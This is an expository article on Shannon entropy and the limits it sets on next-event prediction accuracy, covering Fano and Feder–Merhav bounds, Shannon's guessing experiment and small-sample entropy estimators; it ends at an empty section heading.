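# Shannon entropy as a measure of how hard the next event in a sequence is to predict

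## Event sequences, entropy and how next-event prediction is scored

Shannon entropy measures uncertainty. The American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 as part of a theory of communication, and researchers in many fields now use it to describe how hard it is to predict the next event in a sequence. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

An event sequence is a time-ordered list of events, each belonging to one of a finite number of event types. A phone's record of the places its owner visits is an event sequence with one type per place. A customer's purchases in an online shop are another, with one type per product. A company's log of how it handles an invoice is also an event sequence (received, checked, approved, paid, with extra steps if a figure is wrong). *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research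 on the limits of forecasting, gives DNA, website clicks and equipment alarms as other examples. In each case, the task is to predict the next event from the events so far.

Before training a forecasting model on such data, it is useful to know how accurate any model could be. Training several models and comparing their scores is slow, and the result is ambiguous. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) points out that a score depends on the model's capacity and training procedure as well as on the data, so a poor score may reflect a weak model or an unpredictable sequence. Entropy, by contrast, is a single number that we can compute from the record before training anything. How much can we infer from it about the accuracy that models will reach?

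### Entropy with and without memory

Suppose the next event can be of C types, with probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_C. The entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The surprise of seeing type i is −log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 bits if the event was certain, 1 bit if its probability was 1/2, and 3 bits if it was 1/8. Entropy is the average surprise. It is zero when one type has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ C, when all C types are equally likely.

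The entropy depends on which probabilities go into the formula. The easiest choice is each event type's share of the record. This gives the frequency entropy, which ignores order, so shuffling the record doesn't change it.

Conditional entropy takes order into account. Let s stand for a particular run of k events, and P(x | s) for the probability that x comes next after that run. Then

H_k = −Σₛ P(s) Σₓ P(x | s) log₂ P(x | s)

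In words: for each possible history, work out the entropy of what follows it, then average over histories, giving common ones more weight. With k = 0 there is no history, and the formula reduces to the entropy of the event types' overall probabilities. Knowing more of the past can never raise the average uncertainty about the next event, so H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on form a series that falls or stays level. It cannot go below zero, so it settles towards a limit, the entropy rate:

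h = lim H_k as k → ∞

A second definition is the entropy of a block of n events divided by n, in the limit as n grows. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) start from this definition in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* and note that it agrees with the first if the process is stationary.

In the sequence ABABAB…, half the events are A and half are B, so the frequency entropy is 1 bit, the same as for fair coin tosses. But the events always alternate, so knowing the previous event removes all uncertainty about the next one, and the entropy rate is 0.

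Now take a chain with two event types that repeats its last event with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. A and B are again equally common in the long run, so the frequency entropy is again 1 bit. Only the last event matters for the next, which means that H₁ already equals the entropy rate:

h = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

The best forecast is always that the last event will repeat, and it is right 90% of the time. Earlier events don't help predict when a switch will come, so no forecaster can do better.

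| Sequence | Frequency entropy | Entropy rate | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Chain that repeats with probability 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 90% |
| ABABAB… | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |

Someone who looked only at frequency entropy would rank all three as equally hard.

Stationarity means that any given run of events has the same probability everywhere in the sequence. Real sources often break this condition, for example when a shop changes its stock or a company adds an approval step to its invoices. Suppose the chain above repeats the previous event with probability 0.9 in the first half of a record and 0.1 in the second half. Over the whole record, half of all events repeat the one before. Counts pooled over both halves therefore give a conditional entropy of 1 bit with one event of history, the same as for a fair coin. This value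 fits neither half, since a forecaster who noticed the change would be right about 90% of the time throughout.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The simplest score is next-event accuracy, the share of steps at which the model's best guess is the event that follows. This is a harsh test when there are thousands of products to choose from, and a shop can usually display several suggestions at once. Researchers therefore also report Hit@k, the share of steps at which the true next event is among the model's k best guesses. Hit@1 is the same as accuracy. Hit@k is hard to interpret without knowing the number of event types, because Hit@2 is always 100% when there are only two.

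The accuracy ceiling, which many papers call predictability, is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach. In the review, Xu and colleagues derive it by considering each history separately. After a given history, the best guess is the most probable event type, and it is right with that type's probability. Averaging this top probability over all histories gives the ceiling. For the chain, the top probability is 0.9 after an A and 0.9 after a B, so the ceiling is 0.9.

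Log loss requires the model to assign a probability to every event type. The loss at each step is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the event that then happened. If the model gave that event a probability of 1%, the loss for that step is 6.6 bits. Log loss is the average over all steps, and lower is better. Its expected value is also called cross-entropy, because it is the number of bits per event needed to store the sequence using the model's probabilities.

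Consider three models of the chain. All three expect a repeat, but the first gives it a probability of 0.6, the second 0.9 and the third 0.99. Their accuracy is identical, 90%. Their log losses are 0.795, 0.469 and 0.677 bits. The first is too timid and the third too sure of itself. The second uses the true probabilities, and its log loss equals the entropy rate exactly. This holds in general. If the true probabilities after some history are pᵢ and the model's are qᵢ, then

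expected log loss = H + Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Entropy is therefore the lowest expected log loss a model can achieve, though its measured loss on a short record can fall below entropy by chance.

The highest possible accuracy can't be calculated from entropy alone, because it depends only on the largest probability after each history, while entropy depends on all of them. Four equally likely events have an entropy of 2 bits, and the best guess is right 25% of the time. One event with probability 1/2 and four with probability 1/8 each also have an entropy of 2 bits, but the best guess is right 50% of the time. A given entropy therefore only limits the highest possible accuracy to a range, and Fano's inequality gives the upper end of that range.

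### Shannon's guessing experiment

Shannon himself linked entropy to prediction in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), which set out to estimate how uncertain the next letter of an English text remains once a reader has seen the preceding ones. If all twenty-six letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.70 bits per letter. Published frequency tables let Shannon lower this to 4.14 bits using actual letter frequencies, 3.56 given the previous letter, and about 3.3 given the previous two. No tables existed for longer combinations, so Shannon used a person as the predictor, reasoning that anyone who speaks English knows an enormous amount about its statistics without being able to write them down.

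In the first test, the subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and was told the right answer after each mistake. The subject guessed 89 of the 129 characters correctly, or 69%. Errors were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

In the second test, the subject kept guessing each character until the guess was right. The first guess was right for 79 of the 102 characters, the second for 8 and the third for 3. Eight characters took more than five guesses. In modern terms, that is a Hit@1 of 77%, a Hit@2 of 85% and a Hit@5 of 92%.

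The third test varied how many preceding letters the subject knew. With one hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the first guess was right 47 times when the subject knew three letters, 60 times with fourteen and 80 times with about a hundred. The increase was uneven, as one would expect from samples of that size. With thirteen letters, the first guess was right 72 times, more often than with fourteen.

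To get from guesses to entropy, Shannon replaced every character with the number of the guess that found it, so that the text became a string such as 1, 1, 1, 5, 1. The string loses nothing. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the numbers back into the text. So the uncertainty per character of the text cannot exceed the frequency entropy of the numbers. If qᵢ is the share of characters found on guess i, and F is the conditional entropy of the next character, then

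Σᵢ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound holds for any guesser. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, who tries characters in order of their true probability, most likely first. He used rough calculations to argue that it would also hold for imperfect human guessers. With about a hundred preceding letters known, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. If all 27 characters (the alphabet and the space) were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits per character.

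According to Ren and colleagues, Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the experiment online with 683 participants, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. First guesses again improved with context, from under 20% correct at the first character to nearly 80% at the hundredth. The larger sample also showed that Shannon's test was too small to give a reliable estimate. When Ren and colleagues drew only 100 sessions at a time, about the scale of Shannon's test, the estimated upper bound on the entropy rate mostly fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, and it tended to be too low because small samples miss rare characters. With 1,000 sessions, the estimate settled near 1.41 bits. With only the 1,000 best sessions, it was 1.22 bits.

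### Three meanings of "difficult"

The last two figures differ by 0.19 bits because some people were better at guessing, not because the English was harder for one group. When people call a sequence "difficult", they can easily confuse three separate things.

The data limit how well any predictor can score. This limit is the entropy rate if the score is log loss, and the accuracy ceiling if it is accuracy. It depends on the source and on the information the predictor has about it, so a more skilful predictor with the same information cannot do better than the limit.

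Entropy rate also doesn't measure the effort needed to learn the pattern, in data, computation or model size. A sequence that repeats itself every million events has an entropy rate of 0, just as ABABAB… does, but if the million events look random, a model has nothing to copy until the first cycle is over. Ordinary text shows a milder form of this difficulty. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its log loss at intervals during training. The loss was soon close to its final value with short contexts but fell much more slowly with long ones, so the model learned distant connections in the text only gradually.

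The third is the score current models reach. As in Shannon's game, language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, and their average log loss is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.69 bits per token on 925 short stories. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, within Shannon's range. Such a figure depends on how much context the model is given, so it is not the entropy of English itself. Shannon thought the conditional entropy levelled off at around a hundred characters. In tests by Scheibner and colleagues, the log loss on web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters, although on poetry it seemed to flatten out.

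Scores on the same data also change as models improve. OpenAI has published the log loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on one fixed collection of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The entropy of the code was the same for all 13 models, and nobody knows how far the latest model's loss still is from it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using the loss to set shared limits on AI development. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that his own list of problems with the idea includes this "unknown floor".

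## What a known entropy implies about the best possible accuracy

Even if we know the true probability of every event type after every possible history, entropy gives only a range for the best possible accuracy. The bottom of the range depends only on the entropy, but the top also depends on how many event types could come next.

### The accuracy ceiling and the Bayes error rate

Let w(s) be the share of steps at which the history is s, and p(s) the probability of the likeliest next event after s. As a formula, the accuracy ceiling is

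Π = Σₛ w(s) p(s)

A forecaster gains nothing by sometimes guessing a less likely event. Suppose the next event is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A forecaster who always guesses A is right 70% of the time, while one who guesses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right only 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time.

Statisticians have studied the same limit through the Bayes error rate, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when assigning items to classes from their features. Xu, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate* (2022) that the accuracy ceiling equals one minus the Bayes error rate if we treat the next event as the class and the history as the features. For instance, the sequence ABCBA becomes five classification examples: no history goes with class A, history A with class B, AB with C,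 ABC with B, and ABCB with A. The proof is short because the accuracy ceiling and one minus the Bayes error rate are both averages of the largest conditional probability. The result is useful because statisticians have spent more than half a century developing ways to estimate the Bayes error rate, and these don't need entropy. *BER-PEF* (2026), a method for evaluating the predictability of human movement, builds on the same equality.

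The best possible accuracy depends on which past events the forecaster sees. Researchers usually keep only the last few, and dropping earlier events can lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged. The formulas below therefore use the entropy of the next event conditional on the events the forecaster sees.

### Deriving the Fano ceiling

The upper end of the range comes from Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano. The derivation has three steps.

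Start with a single history whose likeliest next event has probability p. The other C − 1 event types share the remaining 1 − p. We don't know how they share it, but entropy is highest when they share it equally, with (1 − p)/(C − 1) each. So the entropy after this history is at most

g(p) = h(p) + (1 − p) log₂(C − 1)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy function. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the likeliest event will happen. The second is the uncertainty about which of the others will happen if it doesn't.

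The entropy averaged over histories, H, is at most the average of g(p(s)). The curve g is concave (it bends downwards), so the average of its values at several points is never more than its value at the average point. The average of p(s) is Π, so H ≤ g(Π).

Finally, invert. As p rises from 1/C to 1, g(p) falls from log₂ C to 0. If g(Π) must be at least H, then Π cannot lie beyond the point P at which g has fallen to exactly H:

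H = h(P) + (1 − P) log₂(C − 1)

This P is the Fano ceiling. The equation has no simple solution for P, but a computer can solve it quickly. In their review, Xu and colleagues credit this method of turning entropy into an accuracy limit to Song and colleagues, who used it to calculate a limit of 93% for human movement.

The chain that repeats its last event with probability 0.9 has two event types, so log₂(C − 1) = 0 and the equation becomes h(P) = 0.469. The solution is P = 0.9, which is the best possible accuracy for this chain. In general, P equals the best possible accuracy only if, after every history, the most likely event has the same probability and the other events are all equally likely.

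The 2022 proof's chain with three event types meets the second condition but not the first. It repeats the last event with probability q and otherwise moves to one of the remaining two types, choosing one twice as often as the other. The accuracy ceiling is q as long as q is at least 0.4. Fano's equation overestimates this ceiling even with the exact entropy, giving 0.805 when q is 0.8, 0.62 when q is 0.6 and 0.48 when q is 0.4. The error grows as the sequence becomes less predictable, because the events that the formula treats as equally likely then have more of the total probability.

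### The entropy floor and a tighter lower bound

The lower end of the range is easier to derive. No event has a probability above p, so no event has a surprise below −log₂ p. Entropy is the average surprise, so it cannot be below −log₂ p either. Rearranged, this says that p ≥ 2^(−H). Xu and colleagues prove this for a single history in their work on recommendation. It also holds for the average over histories, because the curve 2^(−H) bends upwards, so

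Π ≥ 2^(−H)

The number 2^H is how many equally likely events would have the same entropy. Three bits correspond to eight equally likely events, and a guess among them is right 1/8 of the time. For any source with 3 bits of entropy, the best guess is right at least that often.

The entropy floor is correct but not always as high as it could be. Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations between entropy and error probability*, found the best lower bound on accuracy that entropy alone can give. It joins the points where the floor is exact with straight lines. For entropies between log₂ m and log₂(m + 1), where m is a whole number,

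Π ≥ 1/m − (H − log₂ m) / [m(m + 1) log₂((m + 1)/m)]

*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) states the same bound in terms of error. When H is below 1 bit, m = 1 and the bound reduces to Π ≥ 1 − H/2. At 0.5 bits, this gives a minimum of 0.75 for Π, compared with 0.71 from the entropy floor.

The lines are straight because a source can mix two kinds of history. Suppose the next event is certain after some histories and a fair coin toss after the others. If a share c of the steps are coin tosses, the entropy is c bits and the best accuracy is 1 − c/2, which lies on the first line. Sources that mix two-way ties with three-way ties lie on the next line, and so on.

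Feder and Merhav's bound and the Fano ceiling are both sharp, meaning that some source lies exactly on each, so narrowing the range requires knowing something besides the entropy and the number of event types. *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014), for example, gets a tighter relation by also using the second-largest probability.

### How wide the range is

| Entropy | Entropy floor | Feder–Merhav bound | Fano ceiling, C = 4 | C = 10 | C = 32 | C = 1,024 |
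|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.125 | impossible | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

With four event types, 2 bits is the maximum entropy, so all four must be equally likely and the best possible accuracy is exactly 25%. With ten types, the same 2 bits could come from one event with probability 0.66 and nine with probability 0.038 each. With 1,024 types, they could come from one event with probability 0.86 and 1,023 others that each occur about once in 7,000 steps. So if there are 1,024 types and we know only that the entropy is 2 bits, the best possible accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 86%.

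The range is narrower at low entropy, but it can still be wide enough to matter. With two event types and an average entropy of 0.5 bits, the best possible accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 89%. It is 89% if every step is equally uncertain, because the likelier event then has probability 0.89 (h(0.89) ≈ 0.5). It is 75% if half the steps are certain and half are coin tosses, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) gives the general range for two event types with average entropy H. The lowest possible error rate is between e and H/2, where e is the value below one half for which h(e) = H.

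The difference between 89% and 75% comes entirely from averaging over histories, because the likelier event has only one alternative and sharing the remaining probability equally therefore has no effect. Whether uncertainty is spread over all steps or concentrated in a few also matters in practice. In an invoice process that is automatic except for one real decision, nearly all the uncertainty is in that decision. If its two outcomes are equally likely, no model can be expected to predict it correctly more than half the time.

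### When the source with lower entropy is harder to predict

Each entropy allows a range of accuracies, so the source with the lower entropy can also have the lower best possible accuracy. This can happen with only two event types. Leshem gives formulas for the entropy rate and lowest error of any two-type chain in which the next event depends only on the last one, and notes that the entropy rate doesn't determine the lowest error. The formulas yield the following pair of chains.

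In the first chain, the event after B is always A, and the event after A is A or B with equal probability. In the long run, two thirds of events are A, so the next event is equally likely to be A or B at two thirds of the steps and certain at the rest. The entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits, and the best accuracy is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 66.7%.

The second chain repeats its last event with probability 0.8, whichever event that was. Its entropy rate is h(0.8) = 0.722 bits, and its best accuracy is 80%.

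So the first chain has the lower entropy, but its best possible accuracy is 13 points lower. Anyone who used entropy to choose the easier chain would pick the wrong one, even with exact entropy rates. The choice would be right if predictions were scored by log loss, because entropy is the lowest expected log loss a model can achieve.

The source with lower entropy is certain to be at least as predictable only when its Feder–Merhav bound is no lower than the other source's Fano ceiling. The second chain's Fano ceiling is 0.8, and 1 − H/2 reaches 0.8 at an entropy of 0.4 bits. Any two-type source with less than 0.4 bits is therefore easier to predict than the second chain. Between 0.4 and 0.722 bits, the order could go either way. With more event types, the gap in entropy has to be larger. For a source to be certain to be easier to predict than one with 2 bits of entropy and 1,024 event types,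 its entropy would have to be below about 0.28 bits.

Entropy ranks sources correctly when they differ only in how probable the top event is. For example, consider chains that repeat with probability 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Within each chain, every step has the same uncertainty and only one alternative to the top event, so entropy falls as accuracy rises.

### What a long tail of rare events does

In many records, a few event types are common and many are rare. For example, a shop sells most products only occasionally. This long tail affects both the entropy and the Fano ceiling.

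Rare types of event can add a lot of entropy without making the best guess any worse. Suppose the events in two sequences are drawn independently. In the first sequence, three types are equally likely, so the entropy is 1.58 bits and the best accuracy is 33%. In the second, one type has probability 0.7 and a thousand rare types share the remaining 0.3 equally. The entropy is 0.88 + 0.3 × 9.97 = 3.87 bits and the best accuracy is 70%, both more than twice as high as in the first sequence. Most of the second sequence's entropy is uncertainty about which rare type will occur on the 30% of steps when the best guess is wrong anyway.

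The tail also increases C, which raises the Fano ceiling at any given entropy. Suppose the likeliest type has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, with the last two equal so that the probabilities add up to 1. The entropy is 1.996 bits with ten types and almost exactly 2 bits with 1,024. The best accuracy is 0.5 in both cases, but the Fano ceiling is 0.66 with ten types and 0.86 with 1,024, even though all the types after the tenth together occur only about once in a thousand steps. The ceiling rises because the formula assumes that all types other than the likeliest are equally likely, so a type that almost never occurs counts as much as one that occurs a quarter of the time. As more types are added at a fixed entropy, the ceiling rises slowly toward 1. At 2 bits and a million event types, it is 0.92.

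Counting only the types that could come next is therefore worthwhile. According to the review by Xu and colleagues, Song's group set C to the number of places a person had ever visited. Smith and colleagues instead counted how many different places directly followed each place, and used the largest of these counts. People cannot go directly from every place to every other, so this count is usually much smaller and gives a lower ceiling on accuracy.

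If C is too small, however, the result is no longer a ceiling. Take one event with probability 0.5 and five others with probability 0.1 each. With the correct C of 6, Fano's equation gives exactly 0.5. With a C of 5, it gives 0.41, which a forecaster could easily beat. Xu and colleagues point out that the right value of C isn't obvious in recommendation, because the candidates could be the whole catalogue, a shortlist chosen by an earlier stage of the system, or a sample drawn for the test.

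### Bounds for several guesses

The highest possible Hit@k is the sum of the k largest next-event probabilities after each history, averaged over histories. The accuracy ceiling is the case k = 1. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the Hit@k result in terms of the error rate.

To get an upper bound from entropy, let P now stand for the highest possible Hit@k. Then

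H ≤ h(P) + P log₂ k + (1 − P) log₂(C − k)

Identifying the next event can be split into two questions. The first is whether it is on the list of k guesses, which contributes the h(P) term. The second is which event it is, a choice among at most k types if it is on the list and at most C − k if it isn't. Setting k to 1 gives the ordinary Fano inequality. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) proves a slightly looser version by the same argument, with C in place of C − k.

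With an entropy of 2 bits and ten event types, the inequality limits P to at most 0.66 for one guess, 0.83 for two, 0.94 for three and 1 for four. The limit reaches 1 at four guesses because four equally likely events have an entropy of 2 bits, and four guesses cover them all. More generally, entropy puts no limit below 1 on Hit@k once k is at least 2^H. For Hit@10, a common score in recommendation, this means any entropy below 3.3 bits.

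The review by Xu and colleagues also describes an attempt to lower the ceiling by using the way probabilities typically fall with rank. This method keeps several of the top probabilities in fixed ratios and makes the remaining ones equal, rather than keeping only the top one and making all the others equal. In several datasets, an item's probability was roughly proportional to its rank raised to the power −0.6, so the second item was about 0.66 times as probable as the first and the third about 0.52 times. With these ratios for the top three, the ceiling on single-guess accuracy for ten types and an entropy of 2 bits drops from 0.66 to about 0.43.

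But the lower figure is a ceiling only if the ratios are right for the probabilities after each history, and the ratios in the review come from tables of how often items occur overall. With the wrong ratios, the figure can be too low. For example, the source with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has almost exactly 2 bits of entropy when there are ten types, but always guessing the most likely type gives 50% accuracy, well above the supposed limit of 43%. The original Fano ceiling of 66% is looser, but it holds for every source.

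### A version without probabilities

All the bounds so far assume that the events have true probabilities, but a recorded sequence happens only once, and it may not be clear what its probabilities would be. *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime* (Merhav, 2026) derives a version of Fano's inequality for individual sequences that uses counts instead of probabilities.

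The setting is slightly different from forecasting. A machine reads one sequence and guesses the events of another, as when a receiver reconstructs a message from a noisy signal. Cut both sequences into blocks of b events. Count how often each pair of blocks occurs, treat the shares as probabilities, and compute the conditional entropy of the target block given the block that the machine reads. Dividing by b gives an entropy per event, H_b. The machine can do any calculation within a block, but between blocks it can remember only which of r internal states it is in. If e is the share of its guesses that are wrong, then

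h(e) + e log₂(C − 1) ≥ H_b − (log₂ r)/b

The left side is the same as in the ordinary inequality, written in terms of error. The last term allows for memory, because r states can carry at most log₂ r bits into a block of b events. For example, suppose there are two event types, H_b is 0.9 bits, each block has ten events and the machine has two states. The right side is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 bits, so the machine must be wrong at least 24% of the time. This bound holds for that particular pair of sequences, however they arose.

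More memory quickly weakens the bound. With 512 states and the same blocks, the last term is also 0.9 bits and the bound gives no information. Longer blocks would reduce that term, but a finite record soon has too few of them to estimate how often each one occurs. A record of a million events has 100,000 blocks of ten but only 50,000 blocks of twenty, and two event types allow more than a million different blocks of twenty. Merhav also proves a form of the bound that replaces the block entropy with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method of shortening files by reusing repeated passages.

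We can't simply apply this result to predicting a sequence from its own past, because the machine reads a whole block before it guesses. If the sequence it reads is the target delayed by one step, it has already seen every event in the target block except the last, so the bound barely limits its accuracy. Merhav also gives an argument that is closer to forecasting. If a machine guesses a sequence well, we can store the sequence as a short list of corrections to its guesses. No finite-state machine can make that list shorter than the compression measure allows, so a sequence that is hard to compress must also be hard to guess.

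Leshem applies the same idea to a program that forecasts a sequence of two event types from its own past. Given the program and a list of the steps at which it was wrong, anyone can rebuild the sequence, much as Shannon's identical twin could rebuild a text from the guess numbers. If the program is wrong at a fraction e of the steps, where e is at most one half, the list takes about h(e) bits per event. So if no description of a sequence is shorter than 0.5 bits per event, no program can forecast it with an error rate below 11%. A computer cannot, in general, calculate the shortest description of a sequence, so this bound explains how description length limits accuracy but doesn't provide a number for real data.

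### Why a learner may not reach the ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the best accuracy a forecaster could achieve if it already knew the probabilities. A learner has to estimate them from past events, and the bounds above don't determine how accurate its predictions will be.

Leshem proves that a single computable predictor approaches the lowest possible error rate as a sequence grows without end. The result holds for typical sequences from any stationary source that produces two types of event and whose probabilities a computer can calculate, provided that one long sequence is representative of the source. The guarantee applies only in this limit, and the predictor combines an ever-growing set of other programs, some of which could take extremely long to run.

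No predictor does well on every sequence. For any computable predictor, Leshem builds a sequence by working out which event the predictor favours at each step and choosing the other one. The predictor's expected error is at least one third at every step, even though the sequence follows a fixed rule and another program predicts it perfectly.

A limited predictor can fail even on patterns that a short program can generate. One example is the sequence made by joining all the strings of 0s and 1s in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Measured by machines with a fixed number of states, this sequence is as complex as coin tosses. Leshem proves that for some rule-generated sequences, every finite-state predictor is wrong half the time while a suitable program is never wrong.

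Peters and colleagues found similar differences between trained neural networks. They compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. In one test, the networks had to predict a final bit that depended on the majority value of five of twenty earlier bits, and the researchers flipped some of the earlier bits at random. Both types trained on 2,000 examples of the same task, so the final bit's entropy and the accuracy ceiling were the same for both. At modest noise levels, the best of 300 trained LSTMs was less accurate than the median transformer, which came close to the ceiling.

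In a harder task, the final bit depends on whether the number of 1s among a few chosen earlier bits is odd or even. Without noise, the earlier bits determine the final bit, so its conditional entropy is 0 and the best possible accuracy is 100%. Yet Peters and colleagues report that LSTMs generally fail to learn the rule when there are more than twenty earlier bits.

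## Estimating entropy from a finite sequence

All of these bounds assume that the entropy is known, but for a recorded sequence we have to estimate it. If the estimate is too high, the Fano ceiling comes out too low, and a forecaster may beat it. An estimate that is too low gives a ceiling that holds but may be too high to be useful. As De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral point out in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), no entropy estimator is free of systematic error at every record length.

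### Counting what follows each context

The plug-in estimator uses observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. To estimate H_k, it groups the events in the record by the k events that came before them (the context) and computes the entropy of each group. It then averages these entropies, weighting each context by how often it occurs.

This works as long as each context occurs many times. Suppose there are 20 event types, all equally likely and independent of each other. The true entropy is then log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, however much history we know. From a record of 5,000 events, the plug-in estimates are on average:

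| Events of context | Possible contexts | Average occurrences of each | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 4.32 bits |
| 1 | 20 | 250 | 4.27 bits |
| 2 | 400 | 12.5 | 3.15 bits |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.6 | 0.52 bits |
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 bits |

With three events of context, about 54% of the 8,000 possible contexts never occur and 33% occur once. A context that occurs once is followed by only one event, so its observed entropy is 0, as if the next event were certain. The estimate therefore falls towards zero as the context gets longer, whatever the source. Here it is 0.52 bits, which Fano's equation with 20 types converts to a maximum prediction accuracy of 95%, although the best possible accuracy is actually 5%.

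Even with no context, the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average, because chance makes the observed frequencies uneven. Two tosses of a fair coin land on the same side half the time, so the average estimate from two tosses is 0.5 bits instead of 1.

Short contexts cause the opposite error. They leave out older events that would help prediction, so H_k can be well above the entropy rate. Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock (2008), in *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series*, measured the combined effect of both errors on simulated binary sequences of a million events. They used the block version of the estimator, which divides the entropy of blocks of w events by w. For a chain in which each event depends on the previous ten, the estimate was 16% too high with blocks of 15 events and 10% too high with blocks of 20. Too little data can only lower the estimate on average, so the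 excess must come from blocks that are too short. But there are already about a million possible blocks of 20 events, so sequences of this length would have too few events to estimate the entropy of much longer blocks.

The number of events limits how long the blocks can be. For independent events and Markov chains (sources in which only a fixed number of recent events affect the next one), slightly more than 2^(kh) events are enough for blocks of k events, where h is the entropy rate in bits per event, according to *Consistency of the Plug-In Estimator of the Entropy Rate for Ergodic Processes* (2016). A million events therefore support blocks of up to about 20 events if h is 1 bit, but only about 5 if h is 4 bits. This is a theoretical result about long records, so blocks well below these lengths are safer.

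Extrapolating from short contexts doesn't avoid the problem of sparse data. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) estimated the entropy of essays written by 18 language models. He measured it for contexts of up to six characters, then fitted a curve to predict the value for unlimited context. With about 45 different characters, there are some four million possible contexts of length four, and Scharringhausen acknowledges that the data are too sparse. Two of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for entropy. Both came from text generated at the highest "temperature", a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, so the true entropy should have been higher than at the other settings. One of the two samples had only 140,000 words, but the other had 10.6 million.

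### Corrections for small samples

The oldest correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds the average shortfall expected for independent events, which is 0.72(m − 1)/n bits when m event types appear in n events. Other methods use more of the information in the counts. The Chao–Shen estimator uses the share of events whose type occurs only once to estimate the total probability of unseen types. It scales down the observed frequencies to make room for this probability and gives extra weight to types that a record of this length could easily have missed. Grassberger's estimator replaces the logarithm of each count with a corrected value, assuming that every type is rare. The shrinkage estimator mixes the observed frequencies with equal probabilities for all types, and gives the equal probabilities more weight when there are few data.

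Consider an extreme example: a record of ten events, all different, from a source with 1,000 possible types. The formulas that De Gregorio and colleagues list give these results:

| Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 3.32 bits |
| Miller–Madow | 3.97 bits |
| Grassberger | 5.15 bits |
| Shrinkage | 9.97 bits |
| Chao–Shen | undefined |

The shrinkage estimate is the maximum entropy for 1,000 types because the method ignores the data here. Chao–Shen fails because every type occurs only once, which implies that the record covers none of the total probability. We can't determine which answer is right from ten events, or even from thousands when nearly every context is new.

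Bayesian estimators start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible sets of event probabilities. They update it using the data, then average the entropy over the updated distribution. The prior is hard to choose because one that looks neutral about the event probabilities can strongly favour certain values of the entropy. The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator mixes many priors so that the combined prior makes all values of the entropy roughly equally likely. Like the shrinkage estimator, it needs the number of possible event types, which isn't always known.

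Most of these methods ignore the order of events, and their corrections are too small when events tend to repeat. De Gregorio and colleagues derive an extra term for Markov chains from the matrix of transition probabilities. For the chain that repeats its last event with probability 0.9, the frequency entropy from 100 events is on average about 0.065 bits too low, and the Miller–Madow correction adds only 0.007 bits. Because this chain produces long runs of the same event, 100 events from it give much less information about the overall frequencies than 100 independent events would.

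The same corrections work for conditional entropy, because H_k is the entropy of blocks of k + 1 events minus the entropy of blocks of k events. But overlapping blocks share events, so they aren't independent even when the events are.

### Match lengths

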